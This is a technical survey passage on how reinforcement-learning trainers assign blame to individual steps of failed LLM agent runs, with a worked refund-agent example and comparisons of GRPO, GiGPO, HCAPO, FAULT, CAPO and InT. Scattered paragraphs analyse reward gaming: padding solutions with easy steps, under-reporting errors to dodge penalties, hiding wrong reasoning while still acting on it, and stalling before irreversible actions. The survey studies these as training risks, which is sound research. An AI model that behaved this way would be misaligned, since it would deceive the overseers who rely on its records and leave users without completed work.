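The number of reruns needed depends mostly on the size of the drop. In the refund run, $V$ fell from 0.75 to 0.25 at step 4. By the usual approximation, about 12 reruns on each side of that step give an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. Detecting the drop at step 2, where $V$ fell from 0.80 to 0.75, would take about 1,100 on each side. Testing one suspected step for a large drop is therefore practical, and takes far fewer reruns than the 331 per failed run that Shen and colleagues used to search whole runs. Most developers can't do enough reruns to detect small drops.

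Many agents use a model hosted by another company, which usually rules out exact replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical requests with the same random seed, and none of four comparable repeats gave the same response. Four is a very small sample, but variation like this is common. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Even with a hosted model, an experimenter can repeat the agent's recorded actions without calling the model, then estimate $V$ from many new continuations. If the provider has changed the model since the original run, the estimate will be for a different agent.

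### Side effects and leaked answers

Restoring the agent's files or editing its history does not undo a payment. Suppose an experimenter restores the refund run to the point after step 7 and changes the history to show that the agent paid the right amount. The customer's account still shows the wrong payment, so the agent would continue from a history and a state of the world that could never have occurred together. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that measuring the full effect of a mistake that changed the world requires restoring the state from before the mistake, or correcting both the history and the world.

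A correction can also make a run succeed by revealing the answer. This seems to have happened in most of Bonagiri and colleagues' web-search repairs, where the model had seen the right answer. In TraceElephant, judges with reruns found the labelled step in 33.3% of runs when they had reference information, such as the correct answer or the test results, and in 27.6% without it. Some of that difference is legitimate, because knowing the right result makes a mistake easier to recognise.

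A placebo rerun will not reveal whether a correction leaked the answer, because repeating the original action adds no information. A better check is to give the agent the same correction at a different step. If it works equally well there, the information mattered more than the location. REFLECT includes such a control, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that it reran the corrected agent at temperature 0, which makes a model's choices nearly deterministic, and the controls at 0.2. Using the same temperature for both would make the comparison cleaner.

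### What each kind of evidence can support

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A judge reading the complete record | The agent made a mistake here, given what it knew | Judges often disagree about the step |
| A constraint check | The agent broke this rule here | The violation may not have mattered |
| Unusual activations in the agent | This run probably failed | They seldom identify the labelled step |
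| Replaying the environment with known correct actions | Those actions could no longer succeed after this step | It misses failures that leave the goal reachable |
| Reruns from before and after a step | This agent's chance of success fell here | Small drops need very many reruns |
| Reruns with a correction and a placebo | This correction saves runs from here | The correction may supply the answer |

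Whether the agent must be rerun depends on how the developer defines the step where the failure began. A complete record is usually enough to find the first deviation, because that concerns how the agent behaved. Identifying a dead end requires knowing what the environment still allows, but not rerunning the agent. A value drop, a decisive error and the point of no return for a particular agent all depend on what would have happened next, and one record contains only one continuation.

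Developers don't need to rerun every failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would also accept a method that reads only the record, if someone has validated it against reruns on a representative sample. A developer with thousands of failed runs could restart the agent in fifty of them and measure how often the steps a judge identifies match a real drop. The judges Shen and colleagues tested would have failed that check for coding agents, but a judge trained on rerun results might pass it.

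## Which steps each definition penalises in training

A trainer who knows where a run went wrong still has to turn that knowledge into a number for each step, because the agent learns from those numbers. Each definition of where a failure began produces different numbers.

### How a penalty changes an agent

In *policy-gradient* training, an agent attempts tasks, and the trainer then adjusts the model's parameters so that it repeats some actions more often and others less often. Each action gets an advantage $A_t$, and the parameters $\theta$ move in the direction

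$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1})$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a_t$ after history $h_{t-1}$. A negative advantage makes the action less likely in that situation. It also tends to make it less likely in similar situations, because the same parameters govern them all. The lost probability goes to whatever else the agent might have done there.

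A cheap way to estimate advantages is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the trainer compares each run's reward with the group's average. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use the form

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j,$$

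where $R_i$ is 1 if run $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $G$ is the number of runs. Everything the agent wrote in run $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$.

Suppose the refund agent attempts its task ten times and succeeds in eight. The average reward is 0.8, so every step of a successful run gets +0.2 and every step of a failed run gets −0.8. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that in longer runs, one wrong tool call at the third turn gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

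Many trainers also divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which would turn −0.8 into −2.0 here. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues against this because it gives extra weight to tasks that the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails. The figures below leave the division out.

### One failed run under seven rules

The table applies seven rules to the refund run. Each rule that picks out particular steps gives them the full −0.80.

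| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −6.40 |
| First deviation only | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| First deviation and everything after | 0 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −5.60 |
| Largest value drop | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
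| Point of no return for this agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Point of no return for any agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Each step's value drop | 0 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.80 |

The table has no separate row for the decisive error, because that error is step 2 or step 4 depending on whether the correction has to outperform a placebo.

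Five of the rules apply the same total penalty and differ only in where they put it. Outcome-only training applies a total eight times as large, so comparing it with a single-step rule changes both the size and the location of the penalty. Dividing each run's penalty by the run's length would remove the difference here, leaving −0.10 on every step. But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* describes that division as another bias. It gives a long failed answer a smaller penalty per word than a short one, which may be one reason models write longer answers as training goes on.

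The training method FAULT, by Zhu and colleagues, sets the size of the penalty separately from the steps that receive it. After each run, the agent lists its own errors, giving a step number and an exact quotation for each, and a program checks the quotations against the record of the run. The trainer estimates a weight for each type of error by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task. The weights determine the total penalty, which the method divides among the steps where the errors occurred. A cap keeps the total below the difference in reward between success and failure, so a successful run with many errors still scores higher than a failed run with few.

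### Blameless steps

*ProAS* (2026) calls the uniform penalty a systematic limitation of GRPO. The criticism holds for a single run, but much of the unfairness disappears over many runs. If all ten refund attempts begin by reading the ticket, that action gets +0.2 eight times and −0.8 twice, which adds up to zero. As *TACO* (2026) points out, a correct tool call gets a penalty whenever a later call spoils the answer, but it also gets a reward whenever the later calls go well.

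Averaging also works for bad steps. After the agent opens the outdated policy at step 2, it still succeeds 75% of the time, so the step's average credit is

$$0.75 \times 0.2 - 0.25 \times 0.8 = -0.05,$$

exactly the value drop at that step. Outcome-only training therefore gives the right answer on average, and its weakness is noise. Suppose five of the ten runs look up the order before opening a policy, and the order of these two actions makes no difference. If the two failures fall at random, both will be among those five runs 22% of the time, and this harmless habit will get a net penalty of −1.0. It will get a net reward of +1.0 equally often. The trainer needs many more runs before such accidents cancel out.

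Long runs make this worse because they contain more steps, and two runs seldom pass through exactly the same situation. Many of the steps in question are good. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) mapped steps from early in training by similarity, and many steps from failed runs fell among those from successful runs.

### Sparing the steps before the first deviation

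Penalising only the first deviation and the steps after it spares the good steps before it. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematical solutions. A small model finds the first wrong step, and the trainer gives partial credit to most of the text before it. Of 3,000 incorrect solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average those steps made up 34% of the solution.

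They also tested whether the correct openings were useful. On 8 of 30 competition problems, a model failed all 32 of its attempts but reached the right answer at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. The number of continuations weakens this evidence. Each opening got another 32 attempts, so a problem could get up to 1,024 continuations, and the model might have solved some of the eight with that many fresh attempts.

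The model also learned to exploit the partial credit by splitting its work into more, smaller steps, so that more text came before the first error. Liu and colleagues reduced this by giving no credit for the last part of the correct opening. An agent trained this way might similarly learn to read a few extra files before doing anything risky.

### Attempts to recover

An agent notices its mistakes and tries to fix them in the steps after the first deviation. If the refund agent had begun to doubt the outdated rule at step 5 and its chance of success had risen by 0.20, scoring by value drops would give that step +0.20 even though the run failed. Outcome-only training and the rule that penalises every step after the first deviation would both give it −0.80.

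*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that the case for penalising every step after an error comes from written proofs, where later steps inherit the error. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the First Error* that this assumption does not hold when models check their own work. They gave three step-scoring models solutions that all had correct final answers. The three models accepted 98%, 93% and 79% of the solutions with no errors, but only 88%, 59% and 27% of those containing an error that the writer later corrected.

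Their alternative marks a later step as wrong if it builds on the error, and as right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. In the refund run, this would not penalise an agent for beginning to doubt the old rule, but it would still penalise the correct arithmetic at step 5 because that step used the rule.

Outcome-only training could discourage recovery too. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) found that models tend to call a tool again after a call fails, and that these retries are more common in failed runs. A retry in a failed run gets a negative advantage even if it works. Retries also make failed runs longer, and many trainers average over all the text in a batch, which gives long runs more weight. In 73.6% of batches, this weighting turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative. As a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems,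 its accuracy rose and then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The model kept calling tools about as often, but a smaller share of its calls worked.

The negative total could plausibly explain this decline, but it doesn't prove that the training discouraged tool calls. Subtracting the same amount from every available action in a situation leaves the average update unchanged. An agent that retries from a poor position can get a negative advantage and still learn to retry if its other options do even worse.

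Evidence from other agents points the opposite way. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that outcome-only GRPO training made a 4-billion-parameter model better at recovering from errors but not at avoiding them. They inserted a wrong action into runs and let the model continue, both before and after training. Training raised its success rate in these runs from 38.6% to 51.3% in a grid-navigation game and from 22.9% to 38.5% on programming tasks. In ordinary positions, the trained model chose the better action in only 42.8% and 46.8% of cases, respectively.

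An inserted action is probably easier to recover from than a false belief the agent formed itself. Still, these results make it hard to argue that outcome-only training generally teaches agents to give up. The rule that penalises everything after the first deviation may be riskier, because it concentrates the penalty on the steps where recovery happens.

Training can also penalise corrections in runs that succeed. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) describes successful runs that get a negative advantage because they took a long, indirect route. It argues that penalising the correcting steps would teach the agent to stall or give up after an error, so its method sets the advantage of those steps to zero. This precaution is sensible because the corrections in such a run are known to have worked.

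### Penalising only the first deviation

A trainer could avoid punishing recovery by penalising only the first deviation. In the refund run, this gives a penalty of 0.80 to a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05, and no penalty to the decision that removed most of that chance.

This calculation of the effect on step 4 assumes that successful runs keep their +0.2 on every step. After opening the old policy, the agent succeeds 85% of the time if it adopts the current rule and 25% of the time if it adopts the outdated one. Under outcome-only training, the average credit is +0.05 for adopting the current rule and −0.55 for adopting the outdated one, a difference of 0.60. If training penalises only step 2 in failed runs, the averages become +0.17 and +0.05. The agent still learns to prefer the current rule, but the difference is only 0.12, a fifth as large.

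The rule works better for mistakes that the agent makes every time. If all ten attempts fail, the group average is 0, every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from outcome-only training. Value drops provide no signal either. Groups with only one outcome are common. In early runs of a simulated household task, Zhu and colleagues found that all attempts had the same outcome in 59% to 64% of groups. Judging a step to be wrong can still provide a signal in these groups.

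In a simplified model of a hard problem, where a solution has $H$ steps and very few paths are correct, Liu and colleagues prove that training that rewards only the final answer needs at least about $2^H/H$ attempts. Also rewarding the correct steps before the first error reduces this to about $H$. The proof assumes that someone can identify the first error, which judges often fail to do in long agent runs.

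### Penalising only the irreversible act

If training penalises only step 7, the agent learns not to issue this refund in this situation. Training doesn't penalise it for adopting the outdated rule or skipping the check, so the next customer's run may reach the same point with the same wrong amount.

The agent may also learn to hesitate. Suppose that it has worked out an amount which is right with probability $q$, and that a successful run still gives the refund step +0.2. Issuing the refund then has an average credit of

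$$0.2q - 0.8(1-q) = q - 0.8.$$

An agent that never issues a refund takes no irreversible action, so it gets no penalty. An agent would therefore score better by stalling whenever it is less than 80% sure, even though stalling always fails the task. Outcome-only training avoids this problem because a stalled run gets −0.8, like any other failure.

A trainer can remove the incentive by also penalising the step where the agent gives up. Some hesitation is useful, such as checking the amount before making a payment. An agent that relies on fixing its mistakes afterwards is dangerous when the payment is final. Zhu, Jin and colleagues raise this concern about agents that improve mainly at recovery.

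Penalising this agent's own point of no return puts the penalty on the skipped check at step 6. An agent that learns to make this check will catch wrong amounts whatever their source. But which step counts as the point of no return depends on the chosen threshold, so this measurement setting also affects what the agent learns.

### Using the value drops themselves

Penalising each step by its value drop avoids these distortions, because in a deterministic environment the penalty matches the action's advantage. Putting the whole penalty on the step with the largest drop is simpler and does little harm in the refund run. In a run where the chance of success falls gradually, it would penalise one step too heavily and leave the steps responsible for most of the loss unpenalised.

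Measuring the drops takes a lot of computation. Jung and colleagues trained their agents for 100 updates with 128 runs per update, or 12,800 runs in total. If a quarter of those runs failed and each failed run needed the 331 reruns that Shen and colleagues used, measuring the drops would take about a million reruns.

They are also noisy. With 32 reruns at a point, Shen and colleagues put the standard error at about 0.08, which makes it about 0.11 for the difference between two points. A drop of 0.05 would be indistinguishable from noise, and reading the ticket would sometimes get a larger penalty than that. But an error at one point affects only the steps just before and after it. If the experimenter overestimates the chance of success after step 4, step 4's penalty is too small and step 5's is too large by the same amount.

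Jung and colleagues reduce the computation by testing only one short stretch of a run. A judge compares a successful run with failed ones and picks the stretch that might have made the difference. The current agent then continues eight times from just before the stretch and eight times from just after it. The difference in success rates is the estimated advantage of the whole stretch. This increased the text that the agents generated in training by 2.4% to 16.8%. Testing fixed points throughout each successful run increased it by 78% on the household tasks.

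The PROVER method rewards good stretches and leaves the penalties in failed runs unchanged. Because it keeps only positive estimates, it will also reward some stretches by luck. With eight reruns on each side, a stretch that leaves the agent's chance of success at one half will still receive an average bonus of about 0.10.

A judge could assign the credit without any reruns, but the record may not contain enough information to get even the sign of the credit right. Zhang proves this with a small example. It could describe an agent that always succeeds, using tool A for some tasks and tool B for others for a reason nobody recorded. Tool A might have worked on every task and tool B only on the tasks where the agent chose it, but the reverse would produce the same record. No method that uses only the text, the actions and the outcomes can determine which tool is better.

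### Pairs of wrong and corrected steps

A penalty makes an action less likely without specifying what the agent should do instead. If the refund agent never looks at the date on a document, penalising it for opening this one may only lead it to open another undated copy. A corrected step supplies the replacement action, so the trainer has two actions from the same history: $a^-$, which the agent took, and $a^+$, which led to success.

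*Direct preference optimization* is a common way to train on such pairs. It adjusts the agent to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid h)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the agent before training, $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the agent comes to favour the corrected action over the original one more strongly than it did before.

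Bonagiri and colleagues propose using their repaired runs as training data of this kind. Their preference for small edits helps because the agent learns from every difference between the original action and the corrected one. If the correction also rewrites unrelated sentences, the agent learns to prefer those changes too.

The pairs are only as reliable as the test used to confirm each repair, and 354 of the 555 repairs came from benchmarks where a language model predicted the outcome. Without a placebo, a lucky rerun could produce a pair that teaches the refund agent to prefer one wording of correct arithmetic over another. A trainer can avoid this by keeping a pair only if the correction succeeds clearly more often than a repeat of the original action.

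A correction that fixes the outcome can still teach the agent the wrong thing. At step 7, the preferred action would be to pay the right amount, even though everything in the history points to a different amount. An agent trained on many such pairs might learn to ignore its own calculations. The preferred action should be one the agent had good reason to choose at the time, such as looking for the current policy at step 2.

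### Labels that go out of date

A value drop describes one agent at one stage of its training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the refund agent has learned to make the required check nearly every time. It now usually catches the error if it adopts the outdated rule, so its chance of success after step 4 is 0.70 instead of 0.25, and the drop at step 4 shrinks from 0.50 to about 0.13. Skipping the check at step 6 now lowers its chance of success from 0.70 to 0.10, so the largest drop in the same recorded run has moved from step 4 to step 6. A trainer who kept using the old label would still penalise step 4, even though the agent can now usually recover from it.

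This happened in the recovery experiments by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, where the trained model succeeded more often after the same inserted errors. Labels also differ between models. Yang and colleagues had two models continue from each step of 1,000 mathematical solutions and labelled each step by whether the continuations reached the right answer. The two models' labels matched for only 79% of the steps, and less often on longer solutions.

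Trainers can deal with this by measuring again during training. Jung and colleagues always use continuations from the current agent. FAULT recalculates its error penalties every ten updates from recent runs, although this corrects only the estimate of the average harm from each type of error.

Labels for the first deviation and the dead end don't go out of date in this way, because they don't depend on what this agent would do next. A stored set of first-deviation labels can stay correct for years, though it may become less useful as the agent stops making those mistakes and starts making others.

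### When the agent writes down a wrong belief

Step labels often mark the step where an agent states a mistaken idea, which may come after the step where it formed the idea. In the plotting run that Shen and colleagues studied, three judges named step 17, where the agent stated a wrong diagnosis it had been acting on since step 6. Penalising step 17 would make the agent less likely to state that diagnosis. It might learn to diagnose the problem correctly, or to make the same wrong edit without explaining why.

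The second result would be worse than no training at all for anyone who relies on the record to find mistakes. It is a conjecture that the experiments on step labels described here do not test. FAULT guards against a similar problem. Its agent reports its own errors and is then penalised for them, so it could avoid penalties by reporting fewer. FAULT therefore excludes the text of the reports from the training signal, which removes the direct incentive to hide errors.

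An experimenter could test the conjecture by training two copies of an agent, penalising one at steps where it states a wrong diagnosis and the other at steps where its chance of success falls. If the first copy made wrong edits as often as before but explained fewer of them, the penalty would have taught it to state its wrong beliefs less often without correcting them.

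## What training experiments show

Researchers have trained models on several of these definitions, though they usually call them by other names. The usual baseline is GRPO, which gives every step of a run the same credit. Much of the evidence about agents comes from two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, an agent does household chores in a home described in text, and in WebShop, it looks for a product that matches a customer's request.

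### Comparing actions from the same situation

GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization), a method from 2025, comes close to training on value drops without reruns. The agent attempts a task several times, and the trainer looks for moments when several runs reached the same situation. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, a step $t$ in a run of $T$ steps with final reward $R$ gets the return

$$Z_t = \gamma^{\,T-t} R,$$

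where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The step's advantage is this return minus the average return of all steps taken from the same situation. GiGPO adds this to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

Suppose many refund runs reach the point where the agent has opened the outdated policy and looked up the order. Leaving $\gamma$ aside, the average success rate from there is 0.75, and the success rate of runs that adopt the outdated rule is 0.25. Adopting that rule then scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50 on average, which is the value drop at step 4 with its sign reversed.

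The comparison works only if different runs pass through the same state. That happens often in a simulated house with a few rooms, but seldom in long coding runs. If every run in a group fails, all the returns are zero and GiGPO gets no training signal from the group. If every run succeeds, GiGPO favours the faster ones. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a success five steps away counts for 0.77 of its full value and one fifteen steps away for 0.46, so GiGPO penalizes harmless detours.

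Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, estimate a step's value by looking back from a known outcome. The idea follows from Bayes' rule. For an action $a$ after history $h$,

$$\frac{\Pr(a \mid h, \text{success})}{\Pr(a \mid h)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{success} \mid h, a)}{\Pr(\text{success} \mid h)}.$$

The right-hand side is the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. At step 4 of the refund run, the ratio is 0.25/0.75, or one third, for the outdated rule and 0.85/0.75, or about 1.13, for the current one.

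The HCAPO method shows the model the successful outcome and measures the probability it then assigns to each of its actions. It divides this score by the average score of the actions in the same run, rather than by the action's probability without knowledge of the outcome. This is a much weaker comparison because routine actions are probable whatever the outcome. The refund agent always reads the ticket first, so the true ratio for that step is 1. HCAPO would still rank it above adopting the current rule, which has a probability of 0.94 once success is known.

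HCAPO multiplies this ratio by the run's return. If a failed run has a reward of zero, every step in it has a hindsight value of zero. The method therefore cannot identify the step where such a run went wrong, though it can assign credit more precisely among the steps of a successful run.

Both methods did much better than GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate on ALFWorld was 77.6% for GRPO, 90.8% for GiGPO and 91.4% for HCAPO. On WebShop the rates were 66.1%, 72.8% and 73.8%. These are averages over three training runs, and the gaps between GiGPO and HCAPO are smaller than the spread between runs. Tan and colleagues took the GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier papers and say they used identical settings. On questions that require web searches, they report averages of 48.3% for HCAPO and 47.2% for GiGPO, but the seven scores they list for HCAPO average 47.3%.

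Some of the gain over GRPO may come from wasting fewer steps rather than from finding the right step. Both methods reward speed through $\gamma$, and HCAPO's WebShop runs averaged about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. An agent with a step limit can succeed more often just by wasting fewer steps.

### Penalising the mistakes an agent reports

The most detailed results on penalising mistakes come from FAULT, the method in which an agent diagnoses its own runs. Before reinforcement learning began, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, diagnosed 2,880 ALFWorld runs. Of the errors it reported, 95.4% passed a check that the quoted text appears in the cited step. Zhu and colleagues sorted these errors into types, kept 20 types for scoring, and fine-tuned the agent to write such diagnoses itself. During reinforcement learning, the agent diagnosed each of its runs three times.

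The weight of each error type comes from outcomes. In the simplest case, an agent has run a task twice and succeeded once. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the number of errors of one type per step in runs A and B. FAULT models the probability that A was the successful run as

$$\frac{e^{\beta x_A}}{e^{\beta x_A} + e^{\beta x_B}}.$$

When $\beta$ is fitted to many groups of runs, it is negative for types of error that are more common in failed runs. The type with the most negative $\beta$ gets a weight of 1, other types with a negative $\beta$ get proportionally smaller weights, and types with a positive $\beta$ get a weight of 0. Because the method compares only runs of the same task, an error doesn't look harmful just because it is common on hard tasks. But an error can still look harmful because agents tend to make it after the run can no longer succeed. Zhu and colleagues state that the weights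 are associations, not causal effects.

The trainer divides a run's penalty among the cited steps in proportion to these weights, counting the earliest step's weight one and a half times. Suppose the refund agent reports its errors at steps 2, 4 and 6, and we invent weights of 0.1, 1 and 0.2 for these error types. Step 4 then gets 74% of the penalty, step 6 gets 15% and step 2 gets 11%, which is fairly close to the value drops. With equal weights, step 2 would get the largest share, 43%. FAULT can therefore favour either the first deviation or the value drop, depending on the weights it learns from outcomes for each type of error.

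The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter model. "Diagnosis checkpoint" means that training started from the model that had already learned to write diagnoses. SEED is another method that learns from written analyses of finished runs.

| Method | Starting point | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Original model | 49.3% | 67.8 | 39.7% |
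| GiGPO | Original model | 73.9% | 68.5 | 40.8% |
| GRPO | Diagnosis checkpoint | 71.6% | 82.2 | 45.7% |
| GiGPO | Diagnosis checkpoint | 80.6% | 83.5 | 46.5% |
| SEED | Its own fine-tuned model | 84.3% | 86.2 | 44.4% |
| FAULT | Diagnosis checkpoint | 91.0% | 88.5 | 43.8% |

FAULT beat ordinary GRPO by 41.7 points on ALFWorld, but GRPO gained 22.3 points when it started from the diagnosis checkpoint. The checkpoint can therefore explain more than half of the gap without the step-level penalty. The fairest comparison is with GiGPO from the same checkpoint, because FAULT also uses GiGPO's comparison of matching situations. FAULT beat GiGPO by 10.4 points on ALFWorld and 5.0 on WebShop, but trailed it by 2.7 on search questions. GRPO from that checkpoint also beat FAULT on search questions.

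Each figure comes from one training run. The ALFWorld test has 134 tasks, so a lead of 10.4 points is about 14 tasks. On WebShop, FAULT, unlike the baselines, trained on a score that gives credit for partly suitable products. When only fully correct purchases count, its lead over GiGPO shrinks to 3.5 points, and SEED does better than both.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that step-level credit helps more on longer tasks, since runs are limited to 30 steps on ALFWorld, 15 on WebShop and 4 on search questions. This is plausible, because the outcome reward is never far from the mistake in a four-step run. But the search experiments also used coarser error categories and scaled the advantages differently, so comparing the three tasks can't isolate the effect of length.

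### Whether FAULT's penalties land on the right steps

To check where the penalties fell, Zhu and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.8-Max, read 300 failed runs and mark the earliest step whose correction would most likely have led to success. They ranked the steps of each run by penalty and averaged the reciprocal of the marked step's rank, allowing an error of one step. A score of 1 would mean the largest penalty always fell on or next to the marked step. FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random ranking 0.266. FAULT's largest penalty fell exactly on the marked step in 82 runs.

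This shows that two language models often agree about which step looks wrong. Nobody reran the agent from the marked steps, so the score doesn't show that the penalized steps were the ones where the chance of success dropped. When the judge marked 48 of the runs a second time, its second answer was within one step of its first in 75% of cases. The reruns by Shen and colleagues are a good reason for caution here, although they tested coding agents rather than household ones.

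Better evidence comes from actions that returned "Nothing happens", since a program can find these without a judge. FAULT gave them 3.67 times as much of the penalty as an even spread would, whereas GiGPO gave them 0.57 times as much. Every failed run in this analysis ended at the 30-step limit, so these actions used up steps the agent needed, but they may not be where the failure began.

One variant of FAULT comes close to testing whether the location of the penalty matters. It spread the penalty over every step of the run, and success on ALFWorld was 77.6%, compared with 91.0% for the full method. But this variant also changed the size of the penalty, and a recalculation of the error weights failed during its training. Zhu and colleagues warn that their variants are not matched controls. Another variant kept the strength of the penalty constant, whereas the full method raises it early in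 training and then lets it fade to zero. That variant reached only 79.1%, so varying the penalty's strength over time seems to matter almost as much as its location.

FAULT also gets a training signal from groups in which every run has the same outcome. By the paper's measure, 95% of FAULT's groups contained a usable difference between runs, compared with 72% for GiGPO and 41% for GRPO. But any penalty that differs between two failed runs would provide some signal, even if it were applied to the wrong steps.

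### Penalising every wrong step in mathematics

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, penalise mistakes in mathematical solutions. A large general-purpose model reads each solution four times and lists the wrong steps. A step counts as wrong if all four readings flag it or, in another version, if at least half do. Each piece of text $t$ then gets the reward

$$R_t = 2\,\mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] - \mathbb{1}[t \text{ is in a wrong step}].$$

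A wrong step in a solution with the right answer still gets +1, more than the 0 given to a correct step in a failed solution. The final answer therefore always counts for more than the judges' ratings of the steps.

CAPO beat GRPO on the average of the mathematics benchmarks for all four models tested, by between 1.7 and 3.6 points. However, GRPO was a weak baseline for the two Qwen models, which had already had supervised training. It took the 7-billion-parameter model from 31.3% to 31.2% and made the smaller one slightly worse, while CAPO raised the larger one to 34.8%. The margins also use whichever voting rule scored higher for each model. With only one reading per solution, CAPO did worse than GRPO on one of the Llama models, which suggests that unreliable labels can cancel the benefit.

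Xie and colleagues also tried different penalty sizes with the same method. The smaller Qwen model averaged 30.2% on the three mathematics tests with a penalty of 1 and 26.2% with a penalty of 5. GRPO, which does not penalize individual steps, averaged 28.8%, so penalizing mistakes too heavily was worse than not looking for them. When the penalty was too high, the model learned to write long strings of easy, correct steps, and its final answers got worse. Liu and colleagues saw similar padding when they gave partial credit for the steps before the first error.

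### Training on a corrected first error

In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) replace the first error instead of penalising it. They chose about 4,500 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed every time in at least 64 attempts. The model compared its failed solution with a reference solution, named the first wrong step and rewrote it. The researchers discarded the few rewritten steps that gave away the final answer.

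In one passage, the paper reports that more than 60% of first errors came after the fiftieth step, and in another it reports over 70%. These steps are short blocks of text between line breaks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro located the errors, so the figures are weak evidence of where agents go wrong.

On 334 of the hardest problems, continuing from the replacement step led to a right answer 1.56% of the time, compared with 0.0713% from the original wrong step and 0.0726% from just before it. In the terms used earlier, the gain from the correction was almost entirely help. The value drop at the first error was close to zero because the model nearly always fails these problems and so had almost no chance of success to lose. Replacements written without the reference solution led to a right answer only 0.17% of the time, so much of the help came from that solution.

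Yang and colleagues kept the replacement steps that had led to a right answer at least once, which covered 1,076 problems. They fine-tuned the model on the correct steps before each error, followed by the replacement step, then ran ordinary GRPO. In a smaller test of the fine-tuning alone, the model trained this way solved 202 of 235 problems at least once. It solved 162 when the training left out the earlier correct steps, and 111 when the training also included the rest of the successful solution.

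After GRPO, the InT model averaged 34.9% on four test benchmarks, two of which allow eight attempts. The model trained with GRPO but without the InT fine-tuning averaged 32.0%. The paper reports a wider gap, 33.7% against 28.3%, but those averages include the training problems.

A more informative baseline used the same reference solutions to rewrite each failed solution in full. The model trained on these rewrites and then with GRPO averaged 28.7%, worse than with GRPO alone. This is fairly good evidence that a small correction at one step is better training material than a complete rewrite. It doesn't necessarily mean that the first error is the best step to correct, since nobody tried correcting a later one. Yang and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the small correction's advantage, that a solution with one changed step stays close to what the model would have written anyway.

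### Corrected steps for agents

Bonagiri and colleagues produced corrected pairs for agents but left training on them to future work, so there are no training results from these pairs yet. They confirmed only 201 of their repairs by running a program, a small set compared with InT's 1,076 problems.

InT offers only partial evidence, because it trains on the corrected step and never uses the wrong one as a negative example. When Yang and colleagues skipped checking the replacement steps, the fine-tuned model still solved 196 of the 235 problems at least once, but its average success rate was 5.1%, down from 7.7% with the check. An agent trained on repairs that a language model only predicted would work might lose more, because agent tasks seldom come with a reference solution.

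### Why the results don't rank the definitions

Each method changes several things besides the definition of the faulty step, so comparing the methods' scores doesn't show which definition is best.

| Method | Tasks | What it singles out | What else differs from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Agents | Actions that did worse than others from the same situation | It rewards shorter runs |
| HCAPO | Agents | Actions that look likely once success is known | It rewards shorter runs and adds little about failed ones |
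| FAULT | Agents | Errors that the agent reports | It starts from a stronger model's diagnoses and learns from groups with one outcome |
| CAPO | Mathematics | Every step that judges call wrong | Models with at least 70 billion parameters act as judges |
| InT | Mathematics | The first error | It uses reference solutions and adds a stage of fine-tuning |

Results also depend on the base model. On ALFWorld, GiGPO beat GRPO by 13.9 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B in the figures that Tan and colleagues cite, but Zhu and colleagues found that it trailed GRPO by 1.5 points with Qwen3-1.7B. GRPO's success rate ranges from 43.3% to 77.6% across the two papers, so HCAPO's 91.4% and FAULT's 91.0% cannot usefully be compared.

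Zhang surveyed 69 papers on credit assignment and declined to build a leaderboard for reasons like these. Zhang adds that papers measure different quantities under the name "credit", because it depends on which alternative action the step is compared with, who continues the run afterwards and how the outcome is checked.

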